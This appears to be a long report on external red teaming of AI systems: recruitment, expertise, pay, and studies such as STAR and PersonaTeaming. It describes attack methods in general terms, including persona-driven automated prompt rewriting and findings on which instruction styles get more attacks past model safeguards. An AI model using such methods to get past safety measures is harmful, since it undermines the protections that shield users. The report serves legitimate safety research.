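# Outside expertise and community participation in AI red teaming: recruitment, partnership, pay, benefit sharing and commercial use

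## What external red teaming is and who takes part

AI red teaming means probing an AI system to find harmful, faulty or unsafe behaviour. A tester may try to make a chatbot insult a religious minority, or check whether it gives confident but wrong advice about a medicine. Developers arrange this testing before they release a system, and often again afterwards, so that they can fix the problems it finds. The work is usually organised into campaigns, each covering one system or one area of risk, with a set scope, group of testers and reporting format. Some testers are the developer's own staff. External red teaming is done by outsiders, such as physicians, security consultants, online workers paid by the task, students at a hacking conference, and people the system may stereotype.

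### From war games to chatbots

Institutions have long appointed people to argue against them. From the thirteenth century the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate, who looked for faults in candidates for sainthood. The colour red comes from military exercises, though accounts differ on whose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military, which had some of its own people play the Soviet Union in Cold War exercises. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the idea into computing by using red teams on classified systems.

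Outsiders first became involved in computer security as hackers who broke into systems uninvited, for their own reasons. For a long time, companies were more likely to threaten them than to reward them. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on security. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were running bug bounty programs, which offered money for reports of flaws. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this history in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

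Developers of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, took up red teaming in earnest in 2022. Google DeepMind had one language model write attacks on another. OpenAI asked outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers, who do tasks through online platforms, to provoke its chatbot. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from eight developers at DEF CON, a hacking conference. That October, a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results. Much of the prompting is now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that 190 were automated and 38 used human testers.

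The term "AI red teaming" is disputed. In computer security, a red team examines a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, while most AI red teaming consists of typing prompts into a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has lost its original purpose. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the term as third-party evaluation, which would exclude a developer's in-house red team. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both internal and external teams, and the phrase "external red teaming" makes sense only under this wider definition.

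### Auditing, benchmarking and content moderation

An auditor judges whether a system complies with a law or a standard. An auditor hired to certify that a company's recruitment software complies with an anti-discrimination rule, for example, must have no conflict of interest with the company, and the verdict may carry legal weight. A red teamer looks for failures to help the client improve its product, and there is no standard for the system to pass. Singh and colleagues say that a red teamer needs independence of mind. Third-party assessment lies somewhere between auditing and red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside evaluators who confirm that a developer's own tests measure what they should.

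Benchmarking means asking a system a fixed set of questions and computing a score. Models do well on one familiar example, the question bank of the US medical licensing examination, but a physician who also works in machine learning told Singh and colleagues that such results do not reflect the practice of medicine. As a red teamer, she can ask what a worried patient would ask, read the answer, and follow up on its weaknesses. The results are harder to compare than benchmark scores because each tester follows up on different things.

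Red teamers produce offending material on purpose, before users come across it, whereas content moderators decide whether to remove material that already exists, such as a post that a user has flagged as harassment. Gillespie and colleagues find the two jobs uncomfortably alike in the kinds of content that workers face and in the industry's reliance on contingent labour.

Red teaming cannot certify a system as safe because, as CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The results describe the system only at one time and under particular conditions. One practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues compared red teaming to a Covid-19 antigen test, where a positive result is much more informative than a negative one.

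### The four steps

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Most of the exercises they studied follow the same four steps.

Organisers start by recruiting testers, whom they choose based on the risks that concern them. For its language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and biased portrayals, so it needed different testers.

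Next they give the testers access. Testing an early version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product ships. Testing the released version shows how the actual product behaves, but by then the public is already using it. The interface also affects what testers can do, since programming access lets them run prompts in bulk, while the ordinary chat window shows them what a customer sees.

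The testers then try to elicit bad behaviour, mostly by writing prompts and adapting to the responses. The prompts can look harmless. For example, Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that opened in 2023, invited innocent-looking prompts that lead an image generator to produce unsafe pictures.

Finally, someone analyses the results, decides which count as failures, and uses them to fix the system or test later systems. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more widely.

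All four steps require an existing system. Singh and colleagues see this as an imbalance of power, because the public can comment on the product but has little influence on how it is developed.

### Who takes part

Two questions separate the kinds of participant better than job titles do: who pays them, and who decides what they look for.

| Participant | Who pays | Who sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|
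| Employee | The developer, through a salary | The developer |
| Contracted expert | Usually the developer, in money or in kind | The developer at first; the expert may widen it |
| Specialist firm | The client, often a smaller company without its own red team | The client, through the contract |
| Crowdworker | A platform or data vendor, with the client's money | The client, through written instructions |
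| Member of the public at an event | Often nobody; sometimes there are prizes | The organisers, often together with developers or government |
| Member of an affected community | Whoever convenes the exercise, if anyone | The convener, sometimes with a community organisation |

Employees have job security and know the system, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or voice concerns in public. Contracted experts have somewhat more freedom to do so. OpenAI's internal teams choose the first areas of testing because they know the model best. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers then refine or expand that list. More than 50 experts helped to test GPT-4 in this way before its release in March 2023.

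Public events differ mainly in how organisers define the task. At DEF CON, participants worked from 21 predefined categories of harm. In late 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a pilot open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025).

The last row of the table overlaps with all the others. It describes who could be harmed, while the other rows describe the terms on which people take part, so a member of an affected community may also be a crowdworker or a contracted expert. Some researchers recruit people because they belong to such a community. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied testers who probed for stereotypes that targeted them, and examined both the psychological toll on the testers and the strategies they drew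 from experience.

Who decides what testers look for may matter more than who pays for the testing. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and let them judge what was harmful. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that giving crowdworkers someone else's standard of harm erases their own values. Another found a list of known harms useful as a guide but had seen testers fall back on it even after organisers encouraged them to look further.

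Feffer and colleagues measured how the wording of instructions affects the results of red teaming. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. An attacking model then used every version against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than those of intermediate precision. Worked examples were associated with more successful attacks, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Because the attackers were models, the size of the effect on people is still uncertain, but the practitioners' accounts suggest a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions limits the harms an exercise can find.

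### Who is external, and who is affected

An external red teamer is a tester who is not an employee of the organisation whose system is being tested. This definition includes a contractor who works full time for a single developer in its office, so an external tester is not necessarily independent. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That is plausible for an academic interviewed by Singh and colleagues, who took red-teaming contracts from several companies and did not need the income. It is much less plausible for a contractor who needs the next renewal to pay rent. Another interviewee suggested paying testers from public and philanthropic funds for this reason.

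Whether a tester is external can also depend on the system being tested. If a hospital builds a patient chatbot on a developer's model, the hospital's nurses are internal testers of the chatbot and external testers of the model.

External red teamers don't necessarily have a different outlook from insiders. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) catalogues 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories, of which 39 came from universities alone and 19 from companies alone. Yet all 22 practitioners interviewed for the paper had a background in computer science. Many outsiders therefore have the same training as insiders, and anyone who wants other kinds of expertise has to look for it deliberately.

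An affected community is a group whose members are likely to bear a system's harms, whether or not they use it. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, for example, a prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Such images can harm Black people who have never used an image generator, so a definition limited to users would leave them out.

An employee who belongs to the affected community is harder to classify, because she is both an internal red teamer and a community member. Her experience may well help her notice problems that her colleagues miss. But she still answers to her employer, and the community did not choose her to speak for it, so having her on the team does not replace working with the community.

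The weak point of the definition is the word "likely", which requires a prediction. CSET observes that developers' predictions about a model's impact shape who is on the red team. If a developer doesn't foresee a group's problems, that group will probably have nobody on the team to raise them.

### One finding, from prompt to product

A hypothetical case shows what a participant gives the developer. A developer preparing a health chatbot contracts a diabetes nurse to test it for two weeks. She types a question her patients ask every year before Ramadan: how should they take gliclazide, a tablet that lowers blood sugar, while fasting if they normally take it each morning and evening? The chatbot recommends taking both doses together at sunset, without warning that blood sugar could fall dangerously low overnight or advising them to see a doctor before the fast. She words the question ten different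 ways and gets the same bad advice six times.

Her record contains the common elements listed by Ahmad and colleagues: the prompts and their outputs, a category (medical advice), a risk level (high) and a note on how she chose that level. In the note, she explains the danger and adds that many patients change their doses without telling anyone.

An analyst at the developer checks whether a policy covers the chatbot's answer. No existing policy mentions fasting, so the team decides that the chatbot should explain the risk and refer the patient to a clinician before any change of dose. The team also has to find out how common the fault is because, as a practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "you cannot make a policy on one example". It has a language model write several hundred variants of the nurse's ten prompts, with other drugs and other fasts. OpenAI did much the same with testers' prompts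 for DALL·E 3.

Training the whole model again would cost millions, so the engineers briefly train it further on corrected answers. They rerun the test and add harmless questions about fasting, because a chatbot that refused them all would also fail these patients. The new version passes and is released, and the test set stays in use for later versions. In a similar real case, external testers found GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, and OpenAI built a safeguard and an evaluation in response.

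The nurse would probably hear nothing about this. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told the consultants they hired what happened to their findings.

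## What kinds of expertise red teaming needs

The diabetes nurse in that example spotted the bad advice because she knew her patients. She didn't need to know how a language model works, and an engineer who did might well have let the advice pass. The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed wanted red teams to draw on three kinds of expertise, which people acquire in different ways.

### Technical, domain and cultural expertise

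Technical expertise is knowledge of how developers build AI systems and where those systems tend to fail. Singh and colleagues call it "AI expertise" and place it closest to the skills of cybersecurity specialists and model developers. When Google DeepMind researchers used one language model to attack another, for example, they found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the target's training data. Any user could have seen that the joke was offensive, but only someone who knew that models can memorise repeated text would have looked for copies. The researchers recommended deleting the copies before the next round of training.

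Domain expertise is professional or scholarly knowledge of a field in which people use the system. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a workshop at a medical conference. A participant told GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and asked about surgical options for a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain. The model favoured a total knee replacement, which sounds reasonable to a layperson. But the pain also ran down the back of her leg, and the front of her kneecap was red. She more likely had sciatica or an inflamed bursa, and neither is a good reason for the operation. The surgeon's role in the prompt probably led the model to favour surgery.

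Cultural expertise is knowledge of what harms or offends a group, gained by living as a member of it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites research by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. A red team that wrote all its prompts in standard English would miss this bias. Someone who grew up speaking African American English can write prompts in it, and may already expect the bias.

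Singh and colleagues also count local knowledge as expertise. A student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. At another public event, in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. Both testers knew what a proper answer would have included.

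Testers who know too little about a system don't know where to start, but those who know it well grow complacent and keep looking for the failures they have seen before. A media artist told Singh and colleagues that organisers should look around the room and "ask who is missing".

### The argument for diverse testers

The usual case for recruiting testers from many backgrounds has two premises and a conclusion:

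1. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asks, who reads it and what happens next.
2. People who don't know those circumstances tend to miss the harm.
3. So the make-up of a team limits the harms it can find.

Medical red teaming supports the first premise well. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals for *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. In response to one prompt, GPT-4 wrote an empathetic letter for a doctor to leave in the lobby of a patient's workplace, telling him that he had brain cancer. Leaving the letter there would seriously breach the patient's privacy, though the same letter would be harmless in his own hands.

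Other failures only show up when testers compare outputs that look unremarkable on their own. When asked to fill in a medical note, the model invented a home life for the patient. It gave a White patient a husband, two children and a teaching job, but described a Black patient as divorced, living alone and on strained terms with his family.

Factual knowledge doesn't remove this dependence on circumstances. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests AI advice on clinical consultations. It reports that models with far better scores on medical knowledge have not consistently become better at managing complex cases.

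The premise is weaker for some other harms. Step-by-step instructions for making ricin, a poison, are dangerous in almost any setting, and people don't have to belong to a particular community to object to them. The team still needs domain expertise, because it takes a chemist to check whether the instructions would work.

The second premise is harder to establish. Clinicians do find many bad answers. Chang and colleagues put 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT, and medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots and found problems in 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

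We can't tell from these figures whether people without clinical training would have missed the same faults, because neither Chang and colleagues nor Balazadeh and colleagues ran a second team without clinicians. Some of the faults clearly took no medical training to spot. GPT-3.5 calculated that a woman whose last period began on 1 September would give birth on 30 November, and anyone who knows that a pregnancy lasts nine months would catch that. The knee replacement is a much better example of a fault an outsider would miss, but a few good examples aren't enough to estimate how often outsiders would miss faults that clinicians catch.

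### The STAR experiment

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study by a research team at Google, compared attacks on race and gender groups by members of those groups with attacks by outsiders, a kind of comparison the medical exercises lack. The team collected 8,360 conversations in January 2024, in which testers living in the United States tried to make a proprietary model break one rule of its content policy. Their instructions had up to five parts: the rule, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's own choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Members of the targeted group were to carry out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders the other half.

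Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. Outsiders annotated 38% of the conversations that targeted a group, and members of the group annotated the rest.

The first three rows below give the share of conversations in which annotators thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule. The last two give the share of attacks that succeeded. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference.

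| Task | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judging stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Judging both | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attacking, any rule broken | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacking, assigned rule broken | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The text of *STAR* gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30%, which would make the gap much wider, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The table figures are much more consistent with the separate rates for the two rules.

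As judges, members of the targeted group flagged more hate speech than outsiders did. There is no independent measure of offensiveness, so members may have applied a stricter standard, but the written explanations suggest that the two groups also attended to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse a model that had added a disclaimer, and more likely to object when a model did not challenge a user's offensive remark. This supports the second premise for hate speech, but for stereotypes the gap between the groups was small enough to be chance.

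Members of the group did no better than outsiders as attackers, which counts against the argument's conclusion, at least in its simple form. The gap for "any rule broken" favours members, so the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage. One reason to expect little difference is that the instructions told outsiders which group to target. Outsiders left alone might never have thought of that group, and the experiment didn't test this. The results do suggest that a team's make-up limits what the team recognises as harmful more than what it can provoke once someone has given it a target.

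These findings all come from English-language attacks on one early-2024 model, with race and gender as the only group labels. Weidinger and colleagues also recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than planned.

### Testing skill and valid findings

Some practitioners think the search for diverse testers has gone too far. Zhì, whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, complained that the field has little respect for testing as a skill. People who test computer security for a living have trained for it, but AI developers and their vendors, Zhì said, recruit people off the street or experts in something unrelated to AI. Zhì saw no reason to think their results are valid, and said testers "need some base level of training" or the developers won't learn anything.

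An untrained tester may fail to trigger faults that a skilled one would find, and may also report a fluke or something that isn't a fault.

Training and templates partly address the first worry. Balazadeh and colleagues assumed no experience with language models and began their workshop with a short warm-up. The groups then spent about two hours and found 32 prompts that led to harmful or wrong answers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 20 Korean participants had a 20-minute introduction and optional prompt templates. They rated 52 of their 82 attacks as successful, but they were scoring their own work and the study had no outsiders for comparison.

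How much attacking skill a tester needs also depends on whom the developer is worried about. Zhì's comparison with computer security fits when the worry is a spy or a criminal. Balazadeh and colleagues told their participants to behave like well-meaning clinicians, because such clinicians would use the system. Another person interviewed by Singh and colleagues, an expert in auditing algorithms, felt that specialists like her represented the people who use these tools less well than ordinary users do.

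Training does less to address the second worry. Two to four months after their workshop, Balazadeh and colleagues ran all 32 prompts again on all four models. Many of the faults did not reappear, in some cases even on the model that had first produced them. Every group had included people with technical backgrounds as well as clinicians, so this result doesn't count against the clinicians. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and developers keep changing them. Chang and colleagues found 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered acceptably and a newer version did not. A single bad answer is therefore weak evidence, whoever finds it.

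The remedy, for skilled testers too, is to repeat the prompt, vary its wording as the nurse did, and have a second qualified person check the answer. Chang and colleagues had six medically trained reviewers go back over the responses. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024) describes a looser arrangement at a university contest, where 52 people entered 75 valid prompts that drew biased content from AI tools. Entrants had to supply a screenshot and explain the bias they saw, and participants' votes and an expert panel together decided the winners. Votes alone would have shown which examples people found striking, but not whether the faults were real or common.

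Incentives, as well as ignorance, can lead to poor findings. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a single template that asked for an insulting term for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and changed only the group and the letter. They were trying to complete more tasks and earn more, an incentive that training in red teaming would not have changed.

### How instructions steer testers

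The instructions in the STAR experiment gave testers the idea of testing for harm to a particular group, which a diverse team might otherwise have had to bring. They also shaped the spread of topics. Most of the conversations concerned gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine, as intended. Weidinger and colleagues compared them with two exercises that gave testers more freedom. Anthropic's crowdworkers had clustered around malicious requests and explicit stories, and the DEF CON volunteers around passwords and personal data. The three exercises used different models and different people, so the differences in topics can't be attributed to the instructions alone, but greater freedom evidently did not produce broader coverage.

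The simulations by Feffer and colleagues isolate the effect of the instructions, because one model made all the attacks. Overall, very broad and very specific instructions both worked better than those in between, but results differed greatly between kinds of harm. The most specific instructions worked best only for psychological harm, where 22.7% of attacks succeeded, against 20.7% with the broadest. For physical harm, success fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more precise. Attacks on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm and 5.3% when they mentioned directions for making ricin. Naming the danger apparently led to prompts that the model's safeguards recognised.

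The length of the instructions also mattered, with success rates of 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. Feffer and colleagues estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. An exercise that finds few problems may therefore reflect its instructions almost as much as the system, and Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish the instructions with the results.

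Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies with human testers, and some of the effects may not carry over to people. For example, they suspect that explicit definitions of harm lowered the success rate by triggering safety refusals, but a human tester would not refuse to continue after reading a definition. The effect on coverage seems more likely to hold for people. If the developer had told the diabetes nurse to look for hate speech, she would probably never have typed her question about Ramadan, and her expertise would have gone unused.

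### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

If outsiders do as well as insiders once they know what to look for, a developer might try replacing people with a language model told to write as a nurse or as a member of a minority. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It extends RainbowPlus, a method in which a language model rewrites starting prompts to cover different risks and styles of attack. PersonaTeaming adds a persona, a short description of an invented person, and the model rewrites the prompt as that person might.

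Deng and colleagues wrote four personas by hand: a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The system can also generate a new persona for a given prompt. A language model then scores how well the new and current personas suit the prompt, from 0 to 1, and the system keeps the one with the higher score. In tests on six models, the personas produced more successful attacks than RainbowPlus alone without making the prompts less varied, although the size of the gain depended on the persona and the method.

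This is good evidence that personas improve automated attacks, but not that they reproduce what real people would find. None of the nine experimental conditions compared the invented yoga instructor's prompts with those of actual yoga instructors. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and judged the results, so nobody with the relevant experience decided what counted as harm. Deng and colleagues also cite research showing that personas can make language models behave in stereotyped ways. This is a particular problem when the aim is to find stereotypes, because the simulated member of a group may itself be a stereotype.

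Deng and colleagues accept that automated personas "only approximate real human perspectives", and they built a second version in which a tester writes a persona and the system suggests prompts that the tester can edit. Eleven industry practitioners tried it while thinking aloud. They were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when they wrote personas in the first person than in the third. The suggestions led them to lines of attack they would not have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. The participants found the results useful, but a study of 11 practitioners can't show whether the tool would help an affected community express its own concerns.

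Agnew and colleagues make a broader case against substitution in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024). They reviewed proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with language models, and found that the main motives were to cut costs and diversify the data. They argue that this conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding, the values behind involving people. The objection would apply even to a perfect simulation, because a model that wrote exactly what a Black woman in Tulsa would have written would give her no more say over the product.

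Other projects automate the search for harms but rely on people for judgment. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) starts with AI characters from different demographic groups, whose simulated decisions differ by group. People then compare two of these cases at a time, from a set of 306, and choose the one that more urgently needs a bias review. For *Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs*, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists helped draw up a list of harmful behaviours, and a survey of 250 lay people helped calibrate it, before the automated testing began. Both approaches save human effort, but people won't get to judge a harm that the simulation never produces or the list leaves out.

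### Finding more and having a right to judge

People defend diverse red teams for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that diverse testers find more failures, which experiments can test. The second is that the people a system might harm have a right to judge what counts as harm to them. This second reason is a claim about who should have authority, so counting failures cannot settle it.

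Weidinger and colleagues report that members of a targeted group give more sensitive ratings, and argue that affected communities can judge offences against them more legitimately. However, they found that group members were no better than outsiders at getting a model to produce attacks on that group. If finding more harmful output were the only reason to involve group members, a developer could reasonably hire the cheapest attackers, but group members would still have just as strong a claim to judge the output.

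PersonaTeaming is the reverse case. Its invented yoga instructor helps find more failures, but has nothing at stake and so no right to judge anything. The clinicians who caught the mistaken knee replacement also had no personal stake in it. They have authority on the question because they know about knees, and another surgeon could check their verdict. The patient would undergo the needless operation, yet she might never have noticed the mistake.

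A developer that invites a community only for more findings has a reason to drop it once an automated tool finds more for less money. If the developer instead accepts the community's right to judge, it has to keep consulting the community even in a year when the community finds nothing new.

However, the right is stronger for offence and stereotyping than for technical facts. Patients can say whether an answer demeans them or which risks they are willing to take, but not whether two doses of gliclazide at sunset are safe. Groups also disagree among themselves, so a developer that consults two members may get two different answers. STAR sent sharp disagreements to a third person, chosen by the same matching rule, who could weigh the reasons on both sides.

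Another difficulty is that annotators may have to apply rules they cannot change. In STAR, they judged whether the model had broken a rule on hate speech or stereotypes, but the rule came from an existing content policy. An annotator who thought the rule overlooked what hurts her community could only say so in a comment box.

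## Why organisations rarely build this expertise in-house

A developer that wanted the diabetes nurse's knowledge could have hired her. Developers do employ red teamers, but the teams they publicise are mostly small groups of technical specialists. In September 2025, Fortune described Anthropic's Frontier Red Team as about 15 researchers who studied how people might misuse models in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It's hard to say how typical that team is. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, noted that non-disclosure agreements hide much of the practice and that hardly any researchers had studied it. Some explanations for the missing expertise are stronger than others.

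### Many fields, each needed now and then

Red teaming can draw on a very wide range of knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues list 16 areas of testing in a sample plan, including law, medicine, election campaigns and chemical weapons, and each contains many specialities. A nurse who knows about fasting with diabetes may know nothing about knee surgery. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, adds that testers need several languages to find dialect bias and gaps in language coverage.

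Organisations rarely keep such a range of experts in-house partly because they need each one only intermittently. A large hospital can employ specialists in dozens of fields because it has patients for each of them all year. A red team may need a given expert for a few weeks and then not again until the next product, which may require a different expert anyway, as it did when OpenAI moved from testing GPT-4 to testing an image generator.

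A hypothetical developer needs 120 hours of testing a year in each of 40 areas, or 4,800 hours in all. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that is less than three people's work. But if the developer hires one specialist for each area, each specialist will have nothing to test for about 93% of their working hours.

Suppose that an employee costs $180,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, and that an outside expert charges $150 an hour. The two cost the same at 1,200 hours of testing a year (180,000 ÷ 150), so hiring is cheaper only if the organisation needs more than that.

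| Hours of testing a year | Employee's cost per hour of testing | Outside expert's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | $1,500 | $150 |
| 600 | $300 | $150 |
| 1,200 | $150 | $150 |
| 1,800 | $100 | $150 |

Employing 40 specialists would cost the developer $7.2 million a year, while outsiders could do the same work for $720,000. The obstacle is the number of fields the work covers, rather than high salaries. No three people know all 40 fields, but if they did, the developer could employ them for $540,000, less than it would pay the outsiders.

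Hiring could make more sense under different assumptions. Someone who could cover ten of the areas would have enough work to reach the break-even point. That is plausible for a general physician if ten of the areas are medical, but not for someone whose expertise is a single language. A lawyer could work in the legal department when there is no red teaming to do. Outsiders also cost more than their fees. If finding, contracting and briefing each one takes 30 hours of an employee's time at $100 an hour, a 120-hour job costs $21,000 instead of $18,000, and the break-even point falls to about 1,030 hours. And if the 120 hours cover only one release, a developer with ten releases a year has enough work in every area to justify a hire.

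A developer has good reason to employ experts in the fields it tests constantly and hire outside experts for the rest. Anthropic's team fits this pattern, since the same questions about biology and hacking come up with every new frontier model. Small companies may not test any field often enough for employing an expert to cost less than hiring one from outside, and Gillespie and colleagues expect some to use specialist firms instead of employing a red team.

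### Employees who resemble one another

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because even a company with thousands of employees often has nobody on staff with the missing knowledge. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had asked users to help find bias in AI products. Ten of them also tested products within their own teams, and practitioners said such testing left blind spots. One, who worked on language products, said nobody on the development team spoke the language or knew its idioms. Another worked for a US company with few Asian employees, which had trouble finding users from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries might offend.

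A third team tried to make up for the gap by writing personas of the people its recommendation system affected. But its members soon decided that, as a group of white people, they could not learn how Black artists saw the system from personas they had written themselves.

Academic red teaming has a similar problem. None of the 22 computer scientists interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked with anyone from outside computer science on red teaming, although a few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects. One acknowledged that it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate. But 15 of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study provides little evidence about companies.

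In their 2026 paper on PersonaTeaming, Deng and colleagues describe industry red teaming as increasingly spread across teams that include policy analysts, product managers and domain experts, many of whom may be new to adversarial prompting. This would make the employees who do red teaming more varied, but each domain expert still covers only one domain.

Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in the early years of social media, when platforms also asked their own engineers and other employees to decide what was harmful. The working rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Employees using this rule could only catch harms they could feel themselves, and the platforms often underestimated the harms faced by women, by marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and by people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues offer this as a warning and don't measure how far red teams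 repeat the mistake. Red teams testing unreleased models are worse placed in one respect, because they don't have the user complaints that platforms received.

### What companies reward

A company whose employees are too alike could hire a wider range of people. One reason it may not is that, according to Gillespie and colleagues, the incentives for employee red teamers neither require nor reward linguistic, historical or ethical knowledge.

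For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of them at commercial AI labs, about involving the public in AI development. Many said that lab staff lacked the skills for it, since few had a background in social science or had worked with community groups. It was often unclear who was responsible for such work, and one interviewee suggested that taking it on put you at odds with the rest of the company's direction. Another wanted to do more of this work but ranked it below making language models truthful.

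One reason is that this kind of knowledge can seldom be expressed as a number. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues about developers who wanted to know what percentage of users thought their recommendations were bad. The practitioner could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting and counterproductive. The practitioner also struggled to get approval for studies with marginalised communities, because the company's data scientists first wanted large-scale evidence of a problem. The company had none, since it had never counted these communities among its users. A manager who wanted to hire a specialist in a neglected dialect would face the same problem. To justify the hire, she would have to show that the model fails in the dialect, which she could not do without the specialist.

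Three of the 12 practitioners worked on fairness on their own initiative, outside their official roles. The company gets some expertise for free this way, but has no post to refill when these employees leave.

Both studies are about public participation and user audits, which overlap with red teaming but differ from it, and the last interviews took place in January 2023. Their participants were also unusually committed to the work and may have felt its obstacles more strongly than their colleagues did. The explanation still matters because this obstacle, unlike the cost of idle specialists, would remain even if the company had unlimited money.

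### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

The most direct evidence about red teams inside organisations comes from China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or worked close to it, at technology companies, universities, outsourcing firms and government projects. Of the 13 who gave their team's size, ten reported ten members or fewer and one reported 50. Ren and colleagues identify three organisational dynamics that weaken red teaming, and each also gives an organisation less reason to hire experts.

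They call the first *organisational resistance*. Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it began after the software was built, and four said just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester's team attacked a weather forecasting system and made it report invented disasters, which the leaders at first thought might be good publicity. The team also used a back door to pause the system's sensors. The defenders couldn't fix this, and the leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop. An organisation that doesn't want to hear about such faults has little reason to pay experts to find more.

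*Organisational inertia* sets in when testers get too close to the system or its developers. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults where those colleagues expect them. Another's manager discouraged trying attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed them. Domain experts don't always help. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, but their questionnaires often confused or annoyed users when a chatbot sent them, because little was yet known about how people behave in therapy with a machine.

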